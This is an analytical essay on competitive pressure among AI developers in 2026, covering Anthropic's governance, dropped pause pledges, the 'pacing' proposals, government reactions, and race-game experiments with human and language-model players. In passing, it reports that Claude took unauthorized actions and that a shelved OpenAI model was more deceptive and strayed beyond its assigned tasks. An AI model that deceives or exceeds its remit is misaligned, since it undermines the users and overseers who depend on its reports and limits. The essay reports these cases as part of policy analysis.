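When OpenAI adopted this form in October 2025, its non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, and the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Ordinary shareholders can't outvote the trust or the co-founders on these matters.

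The trustees have no financial interest in the company, but they are less powerful than their majority suggests. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that they can dismiss Amodei only through the directors they elect. One of those four directors, who could break a tie, needs the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*.

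Before it sold shares to the public in November 2026, Anthropic warned investors that its decisions "may conflict with" their financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Anthropic's structure lets it give up profit for safety but leaves it wide discretion over when to do so. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, says the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

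Anthropic's accounts suggest how costly it could be. Revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $16.96 billion in the third, but an operating profit of $974 million became an operating loss of $567 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). The net loss of $23.3 billion came mainly from an accounting charge. A company growing this fast has good commercial reasons to spend ahead of its income, so the operating loss isn't evidence that Anthropic neglects profit.

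Anthropic's spending commitments matter more. The company has promised to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, about $70 billion of it within a year, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*. The total is about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. If Anthropic paused, it would still owe this money while its customers moved to better products. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model lose only some growth when they slow down, but a company with such commitments could fail. So even founders whom no shareholder can outvote have a strong reason to keep selling better models.

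Personal wealth is probably a weaker motive. The seven co-founders own about 10% of Anthropic, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the price of the November share sale, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). They have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which would leave them about $4.3 billion each from these shares. By Jones's formula, people this rich should accept only a tiny risk of death for more money.

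Some rivals also own parts of each other. The Tech Portal reports that Google's stake in Anthropic was worth more than $100 billion at the same price. Google would therefore share the gains if Anthropic won the race safely. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this lowers Google's enmity and gives it a reason to take more care.

### Motives other than profit

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* accepts that some people at AI companies expect others to build the technology anyway and would rather share in the rewards. Musk, who had called AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons, said in June 2025 that AI development was happening whether he took part or not. Given the choice between being a spectator and a participant, he said, "I'd rather be a participant". He added that even if the result was bad for humanity, he would like to be alive to see it.

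Musk's reasoning supports the gamble version of the argument because it resembles the calculation that makes a developer join a race at an expected loss. But the reason he gave was wanting a place in events, which would attract him even if it earned him nothing.

The supplement gives more weight to habit and optimism. It argues that AI researchers have grown used to risks that would horrify people in other trades. Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilisation at between 10% and 25%, while bridge engineers aim for a chance of serious structural failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years. Anaesthetists similarly accepted a death rate about a hundred times higher than today's for more than two decades, because it seemed low compared with the other risks of surgery. They later reduced it with simple monitoring.

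Another possible explanation is that AI executives don't really believe in the danger. In May 2023, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but signing it required little of them. The supplement suggests that some executives who talk about the end of the world may never have really imagined it happening, and that such talk may once have helped attract attention and funding.

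If that is right, the percentages that executives quote are a poor guide to what they believe when they make decisions. If the danger really is 10%, an executive who publicly mentions that figure but acts as though it were 0.1% is much closer to making a mistake than to knowingly taking a one-in-ten gamble. Either would produce the same behaviour, so we can't tell which is happening by watching a company race.

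According to the supplement, some people in 2015 thought the problem might be very hard, but none of them founded OpenAI. This is similar to the unilateralist's curse.

Researchers at AI companies now often say that China will build the technology first if they don't. According to the supplement, this was probably never their real motive, since they didn't say so when OpenAI began. It adds that anyone who thought both outcomes were terrible would at least have proposed a treaty. The second criticism weakened in 2026, when Amodei proposed international coordination that would include China.

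### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's safety policy used to include a pledge that could require it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, according to PC Gamer. Anthropic dropped this pledge in February 2026. One executive, quoted by Semafor, explained the decision by saying that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

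In the third version of the policy, Anthropic promises safeguards and published evaluations instead. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the main change is that Anthropic no longer commits to withholding a potentially unsafe model if somebody else has already released one. From now on, Mowshowitz writes, "there are no commitments, only statements of intent".

OpenAI had already given itself a similar option. Its Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm.

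These clauses let a careful developer match its least restrained rival, as in Polborn's model. Matching the rival adds danger unless the two systems would fail in the same circumstances. If they can fail independently, OpenAI's condition should prevent it from matching the rival.

The clauses are good evidence that developers expect competition to affect how careful they are. They support the gamble version, since a company that writes such a rule is planning for a choice between a known danger and falling behind. Anthropic's change also has a less troubling explanation. According to Semafor, the old rule required Anthropic to be certain that a system past the threshold would be safe. No developer could honestly claim that certainty, even without rivals.

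By June 2026 Anthropic was asking for the world to have a way to stop AI development. Jack Clark, one of its co-founders, told CNN that developing AI was like driving a car with only a gas pedal, and that "at some point in the future we might want" a brake (Quartz, 2026). According to *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, Anthropic said it would pause only if the other leading developers verifiably did the same, and it made this offer three days after filing to go public.

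A developer in a stag hunt would make the same offer, because stopping benefits it only if its rival stops too, and it loses if it stops alone. But a developer that wants to race could also make the offer, knowing that nobody can yet verify a pause. The offer would be stronger evidence of restraint if Anthropic also funded ways to verify a pause.

### The call for pacing

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that using AI to do AI research might soon speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing AI progress. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind.

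The statement says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". This is the trap Miller described, reported by people who are in it, though the belief is also convenient for anyone who would rather not stop. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed the statement but said he would also like the labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

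After that summer's hacking incidents, both leading companies slowed or paused some training and releases. Anthropic also moved teams to other work until they met certain security conditions. But Axios wrote in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that "neither is stopping". Fortune (2026) described the two companies as competing to look the most attentive to safety while trying not to slow down so much that they lost customers to a more capable product.

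Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that public concern grew further when an Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, resigned and posted about it. Miller's engineer stays because a replacement would do the same work. Coxon's resignation may not have changed what Anthropic built, but it seems to have led more people to pay attention.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed that developers give outside evaluators access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree to limit the rate of progress, and that governments then seek wider agreement, including with China. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the one step a company can take alone. Amodei thought even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, because current models, unlike those of 2023,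 are advanced enough to learn from.

Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk replied, "Dario is right," but named no policy. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Hassabis also expressed support.

Such statements are weak evidence of what a company will do. Even a developer that intends to race benefits if its rival holds back, so it has a reason to call for restraint. Altman's promise to admit evaluators is more informative than his agreement, because it would help outsiders catch him breaking his word.

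Some readers saw the essay as marketing before Anthropic's share sale. Warnings of danger can advertise a product's power, but investors also had to consider that the company might deliberately slow down, so the essay may not have raised the share price.

### How the governments replied

President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" within 72 hours of the essay, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express. Alberto reports that Chinese leader Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

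On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed a White House accord on what he now calls "super intelligence". The executives included Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. They promised internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a supervising board committee, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. None of these measures limits how fast a company advances. The accord is also voluntary and unenforceable in court, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* explains.

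Trump said at the event that there would be a winner and a loser, and "you're probably not going to have a second place". In the race models, this belief makes the prize largest and restraint hardest to sustain. The current market gives little support to this assumption about the payoffs, but developers who expect their government to act on it have less reason to think a joint slowdown will last.

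The New Indian Express article also criticises Amodei's plan for relying on export controls to keep China from catching up, whereas in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* a lagging player stops racing when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse. The article adds that Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing information about incidents with Beijing. The White House has since taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents, which might help more than export controls.

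The other criticism is that pacing would be hard to verify. Arms treaties limited missiles that satellites could count, but a data centre where an AI is training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the companies could tell the difference, which could make them more useful for pacing than for any single safety test.

### What changed after September

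In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its assigned tasks.

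This is direct evidence against the deliberate version, and it fits LeCun's prediction that a company won't release a system it realises is unsafe. However, customers wouldn't want a deceptive agent that exceeds its instructions, so ordinary commercial caution could also explain the decision. OpenAI also gave up little time, since it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. It scored 174 on the research group Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. That was five points above the previous record and ahead of the earlier trend, according to *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026). So two months after industry leaders endorsed pacing, the best public models were improving faster than before.

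This doesn't prove the promises were empty. Much of the work on models released in November had probably happened before the September essay, and progress might have been faster without the extra checks. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. But pacing depends on reassuring rivals, and a slowdown that outsiders can't see in the results does nothing to reassure them.

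Outside access to the companies has changed more visibly. Six METR staff now have employee-like access to Anthropic, which can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, though it can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

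METR works inside both leading developers. If both allowed it, METR could tell each how fast the other was advancing without revealing any secrets, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest outside evaluators could do. But the evaluators now mainly check safety practices, and neither company has agreed to a speed limit for them to verify.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit the speed at which AI can improve itself, and pace the most capable systems. Amodei announced some voluntary first steps towards these principles but still called a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that its benefits are great. He also believes companies can build it safely, and said Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe they could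 not.

Amodei thinks the odds of AI development going badly aren't fixed, because careful developers can reduce the danger. He also thinks they can make their rivals more careful. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. Competition for recruits could plausibly spread practices that recruits can see and rivals can easily copy, but it is less likely to make a rival give up six months of progress.

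Amodei concedes that Anthropic has more of this kind of influence when it leads, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is therefore racing to build superintelligence in order to run a race to the top, which pushes its rivals into both races. He thinks this is a bad trade-off, since Amodei also accepts that a company in second place can set an example.

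The events of 2026 fit the gamble version best. Developers say that the danger is serious and that they can't safely slow down alone, and they continue. But they would behave much the same if they thought their precautions were good enough. If they do think so and are wrong, this is the mistake version, and Amodei's promise to stop would not help, because it depends on Anthropic noticing the error.

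### A race between people

Experiments can show how people respond to a race whose dangers they know exactly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and asked each to run a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Each player earned 1 point for the round if both chose safe development and 2 if both chose unsafe. If their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6.

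The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had been unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything. Losers faced no such risk and kept their points from the rounds.

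The table, calculated from these rules, gives a player's average earnings over the expected nine rounds if each player makes the same choice throughout.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At a 10% risk, unsafe development earns a player more whatever the rival does. At the higher risks, the game is a stag hunt, in which each player does best by matching the rival's choice and both earn more if both develop safely than if neither does. Players could also change their choice from round to round, for example by copying their rival's last move. Fernández Domingos and Han included such strategies in a simulation of players who imitate successful strategies. It predicted almost entirely unsafe play at 10% and 60% and almost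 entirely safe play at 90%.

Real players didn't behave like this. Across the three groups, they chose unsafe development 56% of the time in the first five rounds. They chose it somewhat more often when the maximum risk was 10% than when it was 60% or 90%, with no detectable difference between the two higher levels. The risk they accepted in a separate gambling task didn't predict how they raced.

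The rival's behaviour better predicted what players chose. For a player who was level in the race and had just chosen safe development, the odds of choosing unsafe development next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen unsafe development. Fernández Domingos and Han also conclude that falling behind makes people take risks. Their estimates support this for pairs who had both just chosen safe development, where each step ahead reduced a player's odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. But for players who had just made an unsafe choice, the estimates imply that being ahead slightly increased the odds of another, so fear of falling behind is only part of the explanation.

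These players knowingly took a chance, so the experiment bears on the gamble version. It suggests that people in a race may respond more to their rivals than to the size of the danger, even when they bear the danger themselves. But unsafe play also paid more in every round before any risk arose, which could explain much of why players chose it, even if they had no fear of losing. Every player had a rival, so there is no comparison group without one. The findings about rivals and position come from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han chose after seeing that their planned predictions had failed.

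The biggest difference between this game and the AI race is that a player's recklessness couldn't hurt a careful rival, whereas an AI developer's mistake could kill one. Players could lose at most a few pounds, so the experiment can't show what people would do if they thought a wrong choice might kill them and their children. Nor can it show how the head of a company would choose with months to decide and a staff of experts.

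### The same race between language models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the same game with AI models as the players. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4-nano did so 54% of the time, close to the human rate of 56%. The rates for three of Google's Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

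A model can match the human average without playing as people do. The main difference was that people's play varied more. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of play into eleven common patterns and found people in all of them. Every race that Claude Opus 5 played fell into two patterns, both of which began with the two players choosing safe development.

Such models also may not understand the game well. When Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Its choices sometimes changed when neutral letters replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe", even though the payoffs stayed the same. The seven models in the main comparison may understand the game better, but their choices could still reflect the wording more than the incentives. Those choices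 are poor evidence of how companies would race, since a company that cares about profit would not change its strategy because its options had new names.
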